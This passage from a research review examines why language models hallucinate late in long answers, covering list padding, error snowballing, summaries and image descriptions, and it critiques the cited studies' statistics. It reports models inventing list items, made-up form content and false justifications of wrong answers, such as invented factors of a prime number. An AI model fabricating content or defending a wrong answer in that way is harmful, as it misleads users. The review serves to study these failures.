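Questions that call for a list often ask for more items than the model knows. In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) asked 34 models 9,045 questions, each with three to ten answers taken from Wikipedia tables. Their score combines precision with coverage of the reference answers. Without extended reasoning, the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 36.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 35.0%. Many questions also asked for details of each entry, but GPT-5.4 scored only 44.5% even on plain lists.

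Missing or inaccessible knowledge explains most of these failures. When Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran supplied the relevant Wikipedia page, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 34.6% to 84.7%, and the other eight models tested this way gained between 34 and 65 percentage points. The questions never ask for more items than exist, so a model can run out of knowledge well before it has listed all the true answers. This is closer to what happens when a model writes a biography.

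One of Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's examples also reverses the usual order by putting the wrong entry first. Four films won the Silwerskerm Award for Best Feature Film between 2017 and 2022. A model listed three of them correctly but began with *Wonderlus*, which had only been a nominee. One list is weak evidence, but researchers could use their data to test whether wrong entries come later in lists by recent models. Their method grades each entry separately before combining the grades into one score per list, so the grades could also be sorted by position.

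### Do newer models stop?

*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) includes an early test of whether models stop when there are no more correct items to list. It gave 14 models, from about the same period as those Ivgi and colleagues studied, 1,084 prompts that asked for more items than exist, such as two continents whose names contain the letter "v". The prompts told the models to write "no response" if they couldn't answer. GPT-4 gave a list anyway 39% of the time, and Llama 3 70B did so 55% of the time. These rates overstate the failure to stop, because a model that gave only the true items also counted as failing to decline. Wrong answers to spelling questions may also reflect trouble with letters rather than a failure to stop.

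Giordano and Razniewski (2025) tested newer models on a much larger scale in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*. They asked a model for everything it knew about one subject, such as Hammurabi, then asked about every new name in the reply, and continued until no new names appeared. Their prompts limited the model to one of three topics: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory*, or the companies in a German stock index.

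GPT-4.1-mini finished all 30 of its standard runs, typically producing about 1,670 names for Babylon and 163 for the television series. On Babylon, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B also finished, but Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1 were still running after 96 hours. By then Llama 4 Scout had produced about 440,000 names. Giordano and Razniewski judged most of the output from such runs to be hallucinated. A smaller model, Teuken 7B, got stuck adding the syllable "mu" to the name of a Babylonian king.

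Even GPT-4.1-mini failed to finish when the prompts were in Italian, German or French, because it kept generating slight variations, such as "the government of Elam" followed by "the government of Elam during the Babylonian period". A model that does finish may still have listed items it did not know. Two English runs on Babylon shared only about a third of their names, counting exact matches, and names missing from the Wikidata database were the least likely to recur. Some of those names may be real but hard to recall, and others may be guesses.

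A more direct test of the pressure to fill a list has models take items from documents instead of recalling them from memory. Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, gave eight open models 558 real documents and asked them to list items of one kind, such as the requests in an email. The answer template in the instructions could state a minimum number of entries. One email contained a single request, but the template required at least three entries. Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, a sentence that wasn't a request, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan".

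Asking for at least three or five items raised the share of lists with too many entries from 34.5% to 55.4% when the document held fewer than that. It did not lengthen lists when the document held enough items, so the shortage caused the increase. Most of the extra entries were real text that was the wrong kind of item. About 30% were invented, though Barali and Paudel consider this their least reliable figure.

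Most of the models could stop early when the prompt allowed fewer items. Adding this permission cut the share of lists with too many entries to slightly below the share when the prompt set no minimum, but the models also left out more of the true items (24%, up from 17%). With extended reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B produced too many entries in over 80% of its lists, compared with about 45% without it. In nearly nine out of ten of those overlong lists, it appeared to note in its written reasoning that the document had too few items, but added more anyway. This is evidence that a model can overfill a list even when it has recognised the shortage.

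The answer format also affects whether leading models make up content when they have nothing to report. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) showed models a social media post with its like and reply counts but none of the replies, and asked what people thought. The models answered in ordinary prose, in a form that allowed "insufficient evidence", or in a form that required an answer. The table gives the share of responses with made-up content.

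| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Form that required an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 could evidently detect that there was nothing to report, since its prose answers nearly always stated this. Haiku's rate was 0% because it refused to fill in the form. The form included a list with a minimum length, but it also had a field for the general mood, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the list. In a second set of tests, about customer calls without transcripts, Usman scored each part of the form separately. GPT-5.5 made up the customer's mood in all 20 cases but invented complaints for the list in only 3.

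Current models can stop when they run out of items, but whether they do depends on the model and on what the request seems to demand. In both sets of tests, the model could see the evidence or its absence. Recognising that an email contains only one request is easier than recognising that it can't recall any more facts about a judge's life, so a model that stops in these tests might still guess in a biography. Developers can also train models to abstain, but that is a separate question from how models behave by default.

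Models can also stop too soon. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed models 15 words and asked which of them fitted a simple rule, such as containing a double letter. The models were much better at judging the words one at a time than at listing all those that fitted, and across these and other tasks their main error was leaving items out. These models answered without extended reasoning. In a newer model, GPT-5.1, extended reasoning largely closed the gap on this task. All the candidate words were in the prompt, so the models had not run out of words to list. A short list is therefore weak evidence that a model knows nothing more, and the same may be true of a short biography.

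## Whether earlier false statements cause later ones

Language models sometimes assert a claim that they reject when asked about it separately. A shortage of facts can't explain these errors, which are the best evidence that one false statement can lead to another. For *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions that elicit many such errors.

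### Defending a wrong answer

A third of the questions ask whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, and the correct answer is always yes. Another third ask whether any US senator represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and the rest list 12 one-way flights and ask whether they connect two cities. The correct answer to both of these types is always no. ChatGPT and GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, so they answered before working anything out. Whenever the answer was wrong, they went on to justify it. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave its factors as 13 and 745. In a new conversation, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

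| Questions | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false justifications it recognised | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false justifications it recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 82% | 97% | 88% | 94% |
| Primes | 68% | 37% | 75% | 93% |
| Senators | 31% | 64% | 87% | 74% |

Averaged over the three kinds of question, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false justifications and GPT-4 recognised 87%. (ChatGPT's average is nearer 66% if its count for the senator questions, 98 out of 153, is correct.) In the conference version of the paper, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) added the open model Llama 2 70B Chat, which recognised 94%.

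In these cases the model had the knowledge it needed to avoid the second error, but it gave its answer before its reasoning. A model can't test a large number for primality in the single step that produces the word "No", and once that word is in the text, a coherent explanation has to agree with it. Asking the models to think step by step first cut the average error rate from 60% to 9% for ChatGPT and from 83% to 4% for GPT-4. But when Zhang and colleagues combined three problems in one question, both models still got more than half of the questions wrong.

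The recognition test is somewhat generous because every claim in it was false, so a model inclined to answer "no" would do well. More importantly, a model that answers one of the original questions wrongly can't truthfully support its answer. If it says that a prime number isn't prime, for example, any factorisation it gives will be false. In a biography, almost everything else can still be true after a wrong birth date. Zhang and colleagues expected snowballing in open-ended writing too, but didn't test for it.

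### Tasks in which each step builds on the last

Errors can also cause further errors in long step-by-step tasks, as they did with the DNA sequences that Amit and colleagues used. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* has models look up numbers and keep a running total over many turns. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a later study of similar tasks, summarises the earlier paper as finding that mistakes in the history led to further mistakes whatever the model's size, but not when the model reasoned at length before each step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* also reports that hiding all but the most recent turns improved performance. Telling the model to check its own work did not fully solve the problem.

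The history in these experiments repeats the same operation, correctly or incorrectly, so a run of mistakes works rather like a set of bad examples. The claims in a biography are much more varied.

Systems that search the web and write reports are closer to ordinary long answers. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) links each false claim in such a system's work to any earlier false claim it might rest on, forming chains of errors. In the systems from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain came in the first third of the work. But an error in the last third has little text left to influence, so early errors would start most of the chains even if all errors were equally harmful. The links also show only that an earlier error could have caused a later one, because nobody removed the earlier error to see whether the later one disappeared.

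### The same fact alone and in a long answer

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also asked each of the 3,000 questions in their five-part prompts separately, to see how often models get a fact right on its own but wrong in a long answer. All but the two smallest of their 16 models were more accurate when they answered the questions one at a time. For 73–78% of the facts, the short and long answers were both right or both wrong, and in most of the remaining cases only the short answer was right.

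The true inconsistency is probably smaller than measured, because another language model graded the answers and made some mistakes. It agreed with a human on 92.0% of the short answers and 94.8% of the long ones. If its mistakes were independent, they would make about 12% of the facts look inconsistent even if no model's accuracy on any fact changed between short and long answers. That is about half of the measured inconsistency.

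Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found that accuracy in the long answers varied with whether the preceding answers were right, a pattern they call momentum. Accuracy rose from about 30% just after a wrong answer to 57% after four right answers in a row. It fell from 45% just after a right answer to 24% after three wrong ones. They interpret this as confirming snowballing.

Differences between topics could produce the same figures. Half of the 600 topics came from the most-viewed Wikipedia pages in their categories and half from the least-viewed. If a model answered 60% of the questions correctly on easy topics and 20% on hard ones, and no answer affected any other, four right answers in a row would occur mostly on easy topics and three wrong ones mostly on hard topics. Accuracy would then be 60% after four right answers and 24% after three wrong ones, almost exactly what Obaid ul Islam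 and colleagues observed.

They already have the data to test whether earlier errors cause later ones. They know whether the model gets each fact in a long answer right when asked about it alone, so they could take equally difficult facts and compare the model's accuracy after a right answer with its accuracy after a wrong one. The same data would show whether the fifth question in each group is simply harder than the first, but they report accuracy by position only for the long answers.

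They also switched off components of four small models, one at a time, to find out which ones a correct answer depended on. The short and long answers shared more of these components when both were right than when only one was (an overlap of 0.32 against 0.27). This suggests that a model can retrieve the same fact in different ways depending on the surrounding text, but it doesn't show whether false statements in that text cause later ones.

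### Do larger models get worse faster?

Chakrabarti's evidence for error propagation comes from tests of 11 open models from the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3 families, which had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and answered without extended reasoning. The models wrote biographies of 64 people, answered 401 open-ended questions from LongFact++, and described 48 subjects from WildHallucinations, a set of subjects that people had asked chatbots about. Anthropic's Claude split the answers into claims and checked them, using web search for the biographies and LongFact++ and saved web pages for WildHallucinations, but no human audited its verdicts.

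Chakrabarti then fitted a logistic regression to the claims:

log[P / (1 − P)] = β₀ + β₁ × position + u.

Here P is the probability that a claim is supported, position runs from 0 at the start of an answer to 1 at the end, and u is an adjustment for each answer, so that answers on hard topics don't distort the trend. Errors became more common towards the end in nearly every case. In the main comparison, between models of different sizes, the error rate at the start of a biography fell sevenfold, from 97% in the smallest Qwen3 model to 14% in the largest. But the relative rise from start to end grew 39-fold, from 5.8% in the model with 1.7 billion parameters to 230% in the one with 32 billion. Chakrabarti concludes that larger models are less reliable.

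The second figure is relative to a starting rate that shrinks as models grow. The next table gives the results for the Qwen3 models on LongFact++, with the end rates and the rises in percentage points worked out from the published figures. (One passage in the paper attributes the starting rates to a separate linear fit, but the logistic regression reproduces both published columns.)

| Parameters | Errors at the start | Errors at the end | Rise in points | Relative rise |
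|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 71.8% | 9 | 14% |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 56.9% | 19 | 49% |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 49.4% | 23 | 87% |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 41.7% | 20 | 97% |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 34.1% | 15 | 82% |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 28.1% | 17 | 153% |

On these questions, each increase in model size reduces errors at both the start and the end of an answer. The error rate rises most over the course of an answer, in percentage points, for medium-sized models. Facts exhaustion would produce this pattern. The smallest model has little reliable knowledge to use up, so it is often wrong from the first sentence. A medium-sized model knows the basic facts but not the details, and a large one knows many of the details too.

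The other two sets support Chakrabarti better. In biographies, the rise in error rate grew from 5 percentage points at 1.7 billion parameters to 32 points at 32 billion, and the largest model had a higher error rate at the end (about 45%) than the 14-billion model (36%). On the subjects from real conversations, the largest model's error rate rose from 45% to about 85%, so its endings were hardly more accurate than those of much smaller models. Both sets are small, so the estimates are rough. The sixfold increase in percentage points for biographies is still far smaller than a 39-fold one. On the log-odds scale that the regression uses, the slope for biographies only doubled, from 0.82 to 1.65, and it showed no steady trend above 4 billion parameters.

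The answers were also short, with the Qwen3 biographies averaging between 4.5 and 8.3 claims. Chakrabarti therefore measured a decline within the shortest length that Zhao and colleagues compared.

### One unsupported claim after another

The regression describes how errors increase but doesn't show why. Chakrabarti uses the ratio between neighbouring claims, discussed earlier, as evidence that one error leads to the next. The table shows the rates used to calculate this ratio, for LongFact++ answers that contain both supported and unsupported claims.

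| Parameters | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

Chakrabarti takes the growing ratio as a sign that snowballing gets worse as models get larger. But from 1.7 billion parameters upwards, the difference between the two error rates hardly changes, and the ratio grows mainly because errors after a supported claim become rarer. On a smaller set of 32 prompts, with the models always picking the most probable token, the ratio stayed above 1 but no longer rose steadily with size.

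If both claims in a pair are equally likely to be unsupported overall, the difference between the two rates equals the correlation between neighbouring claims, which can be compared with Zhao and colleagues' results. The difference is 0.50 − 0.29 = 0.21 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Zhao and colleagues found 0.18 for Llama 3.1 8B and about 0.1 for GPT-4o. Unsupported claims cluster to nearly the same degree in the two 8-billion-parameter models, but Zhao and colleagues call error propagation weak and short-lived, while Chakrabarti calls the same kind of failure dominant.

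Zhao and colleagues subtract each answer's average, which removes differences between easy and hard answers. Chakrabarti instead pools the answers, so some of the 0.21 may come from topics on which nearly every claim is difficult. Excluding answers that were entirely right or entirely wrong halves the difference for the same model, from 0.42 to 0.21, and a stricter control for difficulty might reduce it further.

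The general rise in errors through an answer explains very little of the clustering. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the rise in the error rate from 21% to 42% would add only about 0.02 to the correlation.

A more serious alternative is that errors cluster because some stretches of an answer cover harder material. GPT-4o, for example, seems to have been less accurate on people's early lives than on their careers, so the errors in a biography that covers both will tend to cluster in the part about early life, even if none of them causes another. Hard stretches come at different points in different answers, so they could produce strong clustering within answers but only a gentle decline in accuracy when averaged over many answers. Neither study rules this out.

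Even if propagation caused all the clustering, an effect on the next claim alone would not explain a steady rise in errors. If each claim depends only on the one before it, with the rates in the table for the 8-billion-parameter model, the chance of an error after a supported claim is 29% for the next claim, 35% for the second and 36% for the third, then levels off at 37%. But Chakrabarti finds that errors in biographies rise roughly linearly from beginning to end. For propagation to cause that, a false statement would have to make errors more likely long after the next claim, and Zhao and colleagues found almost no correlation between claims further apart.

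### Average disagreement and its spread

Chakrabarti's explanation for the decline begins with a comparison between each model and a larger one, usually from the same family, which serves as a reference. For every token x that the model might write next, the gap between them is

δ(x) = log p(x) − log q(x),

where p is the model's probability for the token and q is the larger model's. A positive gap means that the model rates the token more highly than the larger model does. The average of the squared gap, weighted by the model's own probabilities, then splits into two parts:

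average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ.

Suppose a model is about to write the year in which Nisar Ahmad Kakru became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court. It assigns a probability of 60% to 2010, the correct year, and 20% each to 2009 and 2011. A larger model assigns 50% to 2010, 5% to 2009 and 45% to 2011. The gap for each year is the natural log of the smaller model's probability divided by the larger model's. Weighted by the smaller model's probabilities, the gaps have an average of 0.22 and a variance of 0.49.

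Chakrabarti treats the average as the model's lack of knowledge and the variance as "decoding risk", the risk of randomly drawing a token to which the larger model assigns a low probability. If the model draws 2009, it has to continue from there. In a test on 58 biographies, the variance's share of the total grew from 31% at 1.7 billion parameters to 49% at 14 billion. A model can't detect this risk itself because it has no access to the larger model's probabilities.

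The split is mathematically exact, but it doesn't separate gaps in a model's knowledge from how the model selects among facts it has learned. If the smaller model in the example had the same knowledge as the larger one, their probabilities would match, and the average and the variance would both be zero. The variance is high partly because the smaller model is uncertain about the year. The larger model is also not a reliable guide to the truth, since the two models may agree closely on a guess when neither has learned the date.

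Chakrabarti also tracked these measures from the first unsupported claim in an answer. The model's own uncertainty jumped, then lost half of that rise in less than one token. The spread of the gap took 3.4 to 4.6 tokens to lose half of its rise. These answers contained about one claim for every 30 tokens, so most of the disturbance had gone before the next claim. A slight increase over the level before the error remained, which either the false statement or the more difficult material after it could have caused.

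### Changing the text as the model writes it

The strongest part of Chakrabarti's case is an experiment that runs the larger model alongside the smaller one. Whenever the larger model strongly favours a token that the smaller one underrates, a program adjusts the smaller model's probabilities for the next few tokens. This adjustment leaves the average gap between the models unchanged but reduces its variance, by half in the most successful versions. Claude then checks the claims in the rest of the answer.

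| Model | Unsupported claims, no change | Unsupported claims, reduced variance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 54% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46% | 12% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 61% | 39% |
| Qwen3 4B | 37% | 22% |
| Qwen3 8B | 35% | 13% |
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 9% |

These are relative reductions of 35% to 74%. The answers barely changed in length and contained at most 10% fewer claims, so the models didn't become more accurate by saying much less. The table shows each model's best setting, chosen after the results were known, and the Qwen3 and OLMo figures are based on only about 20 answers per model. The reductions are still too large to dismiss as chance.

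One objection is that the larger model supplies the knowledge that the smaller one lacks. Chakrabarti replies that the average gap between them stays fixed, so the smaller model moves no closer to the larger one on average. The program also suppresses both tokens to which the larger model assigns higher probability and tokens to which it assigns low probability, so it doesn't simply pass on the larger model's answer.

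The example of Kakru's promotion supports this reply only in part. Halving the variance without changing the average raises the probability of 2010 from 60% to 80%. The probability of 2009, which the larger model rates as unlikely, falls from 20% to 11%. The probability of 2011 also falls, from 20% to 9%, even though the larger model rates that year more highly than the smaller one does. If 2011 had been the right year, the adjustment would have made the correct answer less likely. But the program still uses the larger model's probabilities to determine which of the smaller model's candidates are safe, and those probabilities reflect the larger model's knowledge. Holding the average fixed limits the influence of that knowledge but doesn't eliminate it.

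The program also keeps intervening for the rest of the answer, changing the probabilities of 16 to 48 tokens out of about 256, so it may prevent each later error directly, whether or not an earlier error would have caused it. The models here also drew tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so some of their errors were unlucky draws. Zhao and colleagues always took the most probable token, which leaves no unlucky draws to prevent. Disturbing the text doesn't seem to have been enough alone, though, since settings meant to increase the variance brought no improvement in the Qwen3 and OLMo models.

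A second version of the experiment tests more directly whether one false claim causes another. It leaves a false claim in place and adjusts only the tokens between that claim and the next one. Chakrabarti chose answers in which the next claim was also unsupported, and reports that the adjustment prevented 21% to 60% of these second errors.

This result is hard to interpret because Chakrabarti picked only answers whose second claim was unsupported. Any change that made the model write a new continuation would have produced some supported claims by chance. In the mixed answers described above, the 8-billion Qwen3 model followed an unsupported claim with another one 50% of the time, compared with 61% to 67% in the selected answers after the adjustment. For the 1.7-billion model, the rates were 68% and 72% to 79%. Only the 4-billion model had a lower rate after the adjustment (48% to 50%, compared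 with 60%). The selected answers may have been harder than average, but the effect of the adjustment can't be measured without a comparison group in which the unadjusted model rewrote the second claim.

Sadi and colleagues did make a comparison of this kind, but they had trouble finding suitable answers. The questions they first wrote themselves produced at most one case of a model building on its own error. They found enough cases only after switching to SimpleQA, a collection of deliberately obscure questions. Models may therefore build on false statements mainly when they know little about the subject. If so, a lack of reliable facts would cause the first errors, and building on those errors would add more.

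### Confidence in follow-on errors, and subjects without a Wikipedia page

Facts exhaustion predicts that a model will be less sure of its later claims, but Chakrabarti reports what looks like the opposite. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely repeated samples disagree, was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first unsupported claim in an answer. These follow-on errors were also nearly four times as common as first errors (10,900 against 2,858). If low entropy means confidence, models are more confident in follow-on errors than in first errors.

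Low entropy can have a cause other than confidence. Chakrabarti compared each claim with 25 other answers to the same prompt and recorded whether each answer supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. A claim that no other answer mentions gets 25 verdicts of "neither", so its entropy is zero. If one answer supports the claim and the other 24 ignore it, the entropy is 0.168. The average for follow-on errors by the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was 0.167. We would expect an average this low if the errors were obscure details that the model mentions once and never repeats, and facts exhaustion predicts more of those as an answer goes on. Asking the model directly about each claim several times would show whether it was confident.

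Chakrabarti's last argument that missing knowledge is not the main cause uses 48 subjects from real conversations, half of which have no Wikipedia page. If missing knowledge were the main cause, the decline should be worse for subjects without a page. Instead, errors rose significantly in 10 of the 11 models on subjects with a page, and in only 6 on subjects without one. For subjects with a page, the relative rise reached 110% to 136% in the largest models.

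This is weaker evidence against facts exhaustion than it first appears. That explanation predicts an earlier and steeper fall in accuracy for obscure subjects, but a model that knows almost nothing about a subject will make errors from the first sentence, so its accuracy has little room to fall. If the subject has a Wikipedia page, the model has some reliable facts to use before it runs out. The relative measure also exaggerates the contrast. An error rate that goes from 30% to 50% has risen by 67%, while one that goes from 70% to 90% has risen by only 29%, although both have risen by 20 percentage points.

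## Late errors when the facts are supplied: summaries and image descriptions

When a model summarises a document or describes a photograph, the input supplies the facts. The model doesn't need to remember when Nisar Ahmad Kakru became Chief Justice if the document gives the date. If errors still increase towards the end of a summary, a lack of stored knowledge can't be the whole cause. Tu and colleagues' biographies provide some evidence of this, since GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro still made more unsupported claims later in the text when given Wikipedia passages.

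A model can still run out of material when it is given a source, though. A document has a limited number of main points, and a photograph has a limited number of recognisable objects. A model that keeps writing after covering them is in much the same position as one that has used up the facts it learned in training.

### The last fifth of a summary

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, had four models summarise Wikipedia texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They asked for short summaries of 100 to 200 words and long ones of about 30% of the source's length. The models fell well short of the longer targets. For 7,000-token sources, the target was 1,400 to 1,750 words, but the models' averages ranged from 751 to 925.

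To score a summary, Yang and colleagues split it into atomic claims. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, scored each claim from 0 to 1 against every part of the source, and they kept the highest score. They divided each summary into five equal parts and averaged the scores in each. Their measure of late errors, which they call sensitivity, is the average for the first four parts minus the average for the last, in points.

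In the paper's main text, Llama 3.1 8B's score for 8,000-token sources falls from 0.76 in the first fifth to 0.61 in the last. The model label is probably wrong, because the appendix lists the same scores, for all eight source lengths, under GPT-4o mini. In two places, the appendix lists different scores for Llama, which fall from 0.74 to 0.67 at 8,000 tokens. Both models' scores decline, so the main finding stands. The next table uses the appendix's labels and averages the published scores over the eight source lengths.

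| Model | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth | End gap, long summaries | End gap, short summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 8.3 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.7 | 4.8 |

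Only GPT-4o mini's summaries become steadily less faithful as they go on. Llama's long summaries stay about equally faithful for the first four-fifths of their length and then become less so, while Mistral's hardly change. Llama's summaries of scientific papers, medical papers and government reports are also least faithful at the end, on average, by 1 to 12 points depending on the source's type and length.

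The last column is hard to explain by facts exhaustion. The end gap is about as large in short summaries as in long ones, and for GPT-4o mini and Mistral it is larger in the short ones, although Yang and colleagues describe the problem as more severe in long summaries. Given 7,000 tokens of source text, GPT-4o mini wrote short summaries of 172 words on average, and their scores fell from 0.87 in the first fifth to 0.68 in the last. A source that long contains far more facts than fit in 172 words, so the model can't have run out of them.

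Many summaries end with a general statement about the subject's importance or legacy. Such a statement draws on the whole document, so a scorer that checks one part of the document at a time may find no support for it. This would explain why Llama's scores drop only in the last fifth and why the drop appears at any length. Sorting the claims in the last fifth by type would test this explanation.

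The results also count against a simple version of the long-context explanation, in which any preceding text lowers accuracy. The first fifth of Llama's short summaries scored 0.80 with an 8,000-token source and 0.73 with a 1,000-token source, even though the longer source puts far more text before the summary. If preceding text does lower accuracy, the effect must come mainly from the model's own text.

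The study probably misses some exhaustion because Yang and colleagues discarded summaries that repeated sentences or whole paragraphs, which the models often produced from longer sources. In the list experiments, repetition was one of the main things models did once they had no more right answers, so the discarded summaries may have been the clearest cases of a model with nothing left to report.

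### Human summaries

People also tend to put the main points first, so a decline could be normal in summaries. To check, Yang and colleagues scored human-written summaries of news articles of about 2,000 tokens and compared them with Llama's. The scores for the human summaries dipped in the middle and recovered, whereas Llama's fell below 0.6 at the end.

The decline is therefore not inevitable. But the human writers didn't have to reach the length set for Llama, so the comparison doesn't show what people would do if they had to.

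### Attention to the model's own words

Yang and colleagues favour an explanation based on attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs each earlier token when it computes the next one. They suggest that as a summary grows, the model attends more to what it has written and less to the source. They measured average attention weights for the first, middle and last sentences. The last sentence's weights were nearly four times those of the other two in Llama, but all three were similar in Mistral, whose long summaries barely decline.

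This is a correlation, and the detailed comparison covers only two models. The direction of cause is also unclear. Once a model has used a document's main points, the document is less useful for what remains to be written, so the shift in attention could just as easily be a result of exhaustion as a separate cause of the late errors.

Research on image descriptions shows how misleading such correlations can be. *CRoPS* (2026) reports that the later parts of a description depend less on the image and mainly on the text already written. Several earlier studies concluded that models invent objects because they stop attending to the image. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with about 5,000 photographs and LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text). Attention to the image fell as the description went on, for real and invented objects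 alike. At most positions, invented objects received at least as much attention as real ones.

The average over all positions showed the opposite because invented objects mostly come late, when attention to everything is low. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Real objects are also more likely to be mentioned again, and repeated mentions receive less attention than first ones. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference between real and invented objects largely disappeared. Yang and colleagues made no such comparison for summaries, so their attention figures may reflect only the last sentence's position.

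### Four attempts to repair the ending

A remedy that works can say something about the cause. Yang and colleagues tried four with Llama and 7,000-token sources.

| Method | Average of first four fifths | Last fifth | End gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B unchanged | 0.74 | 0.64 | 10.3 |
| Source summarised in chunks, then merged | 0.77 | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| Version trained to write long texts | 0.77 | 0.70 | 6.5 |
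| Sparse attention | 0.76 | 0.69 | 7.0 |
| Decoding that favours the source | 0.80 | 0.64 | 15.8 |

The first remedy divides the source into chunks of 2,048 tokens, has the model summarise each one separately, and merges the results. This nearly removed the gap. Similarly, in the topic experiment with biographies, GPT-4o was more accurate when it wrote 200 words on each of two topics than 400 words on one. Facts exhaustion could explain why chunking helps, because each chunk gives the model a new set of main points. But the model also has less text to read and less of its own writing to attend to for each chunk, so the result is consistent with all the explanations.

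The last row of the table is more useful because it is the closest thing in the study to a test of the attention explanation. That method, AdaCAD, adjusts the model's token probabilities to give the source more influence relative to stored knowledge. If summaries go wrong at the end because the source has lost its influence, AdaCAD should help most there. Instead, it improved the first four-fifths of the summaries and had no effect on the last fifth. This result goes against the attention explanation, but one method on one set of sources is not conclusive.

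The version trained to write long texts also makes it harder to explain late errors by length alone. Its summaries averaged 3,291 words, about four times as many as Llama's, yet their last fifth scored higher (0.70 against 0.64).

### Giving a model less to describe

Photographs allow a more direct test of exhaustion, because an experimenter can change how much there is to describe. Earlier work, which *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?* (2024) summarises, had already found that invented objects tend to come late in descriptions. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, asked whether length itself was responsible. Their main models were LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4. They gave each object a relative position, from 0 at the start of the description to 1 at the end:

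relative position = place of the object in the text / length of the text.

In one experiment they cropped each photograph to a central square with about a third of the original area and relabelled the remaining objects by hand. In another they kept the photograph whole, put two sentences describing it in the prompt, and asked for other details. Both changes made invented objects appear earlier.

In a follow-up, Zheng and colleagues gave the model zero, one or two sentences describing the image, and used chatty requests for more detail as filler to keep every prompt at four sentences. The more description the prompt contained, the earlier invented objects appeared in the model's response.

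This test closely resembles the earlier one, in which the prompt supplies familiar true facts and asks for others. The supplied sentences are true, so error propagation should not cause a change, and the amount of text is an unlikely cause because the prompts are matched. Cropping is cleaner in this respect because it adds no text.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the errors to coherence and completeness, and don't use the term "facts exhaustion". To be coherent, a description has to fit what came before without repeating it. It also has to seem complete, so a model with too few recognisable objects left will extrapolate. They write that when the prompt has already covered some real objects, the model has fewer left to describe and turns to uncertain ones sooner.

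This is facts exhaustion applied to an image. The rule against repetition is part of the same argument, because a model that could mention the dog again wouldn't have to invent a cat. The accounts differ over the role of consistency with earlier text. Zheng and colleagues think that the need for consistency pulls the model's attention towards parts of the image it has already described, while the need for new content pushes it elsewhere, and that the resulting scattered attention produces errors. Their evidence is that invented objects in the same description have more similar attention patterns than real ones do. Facts exhaustion doesn't depend on this mechanism, and the evidence for the mechanism is again a correlation.

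Another of their results suggests that the preceding text matters less than the image. They had models describe each photograph in response to five different prompts and checked which invented objects recurred. About 30% of the invented objects appeared in only one of the five descriptions. If one error led to the next, descriptions that began differently should contain different invented objects. Instead, the models returned to the same few objects, presumably the ones that the scene made plausible.

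### What a change in position leaves out

The cropping and two-sentence experiments used only 50 photographs, and they measured the relative position of invented objects, not their number. Suppose a 100-word description contains one invented object, at word 80, a relative position of 0.80. If the prompt already covers the content of the first 40 words and the model leaves them out, the same object appears at word 40 of 60, so its relative position falls to 0.67 even though the number of invented objects hasn't changed.

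Even then, a larger share of the remaining objects would be false, as facts exhaustion predicts. But testing the stronger prediction, that the model invents additional objects to fill the space, requires counting the invented objects in each description before and after the change. Cropping complicates this count, because a model shown the edge of a dining table may mention chairs that were in the original photograph but are now outside the frame. The new labels count those chairs as invented.

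### Why a model doesn't stop

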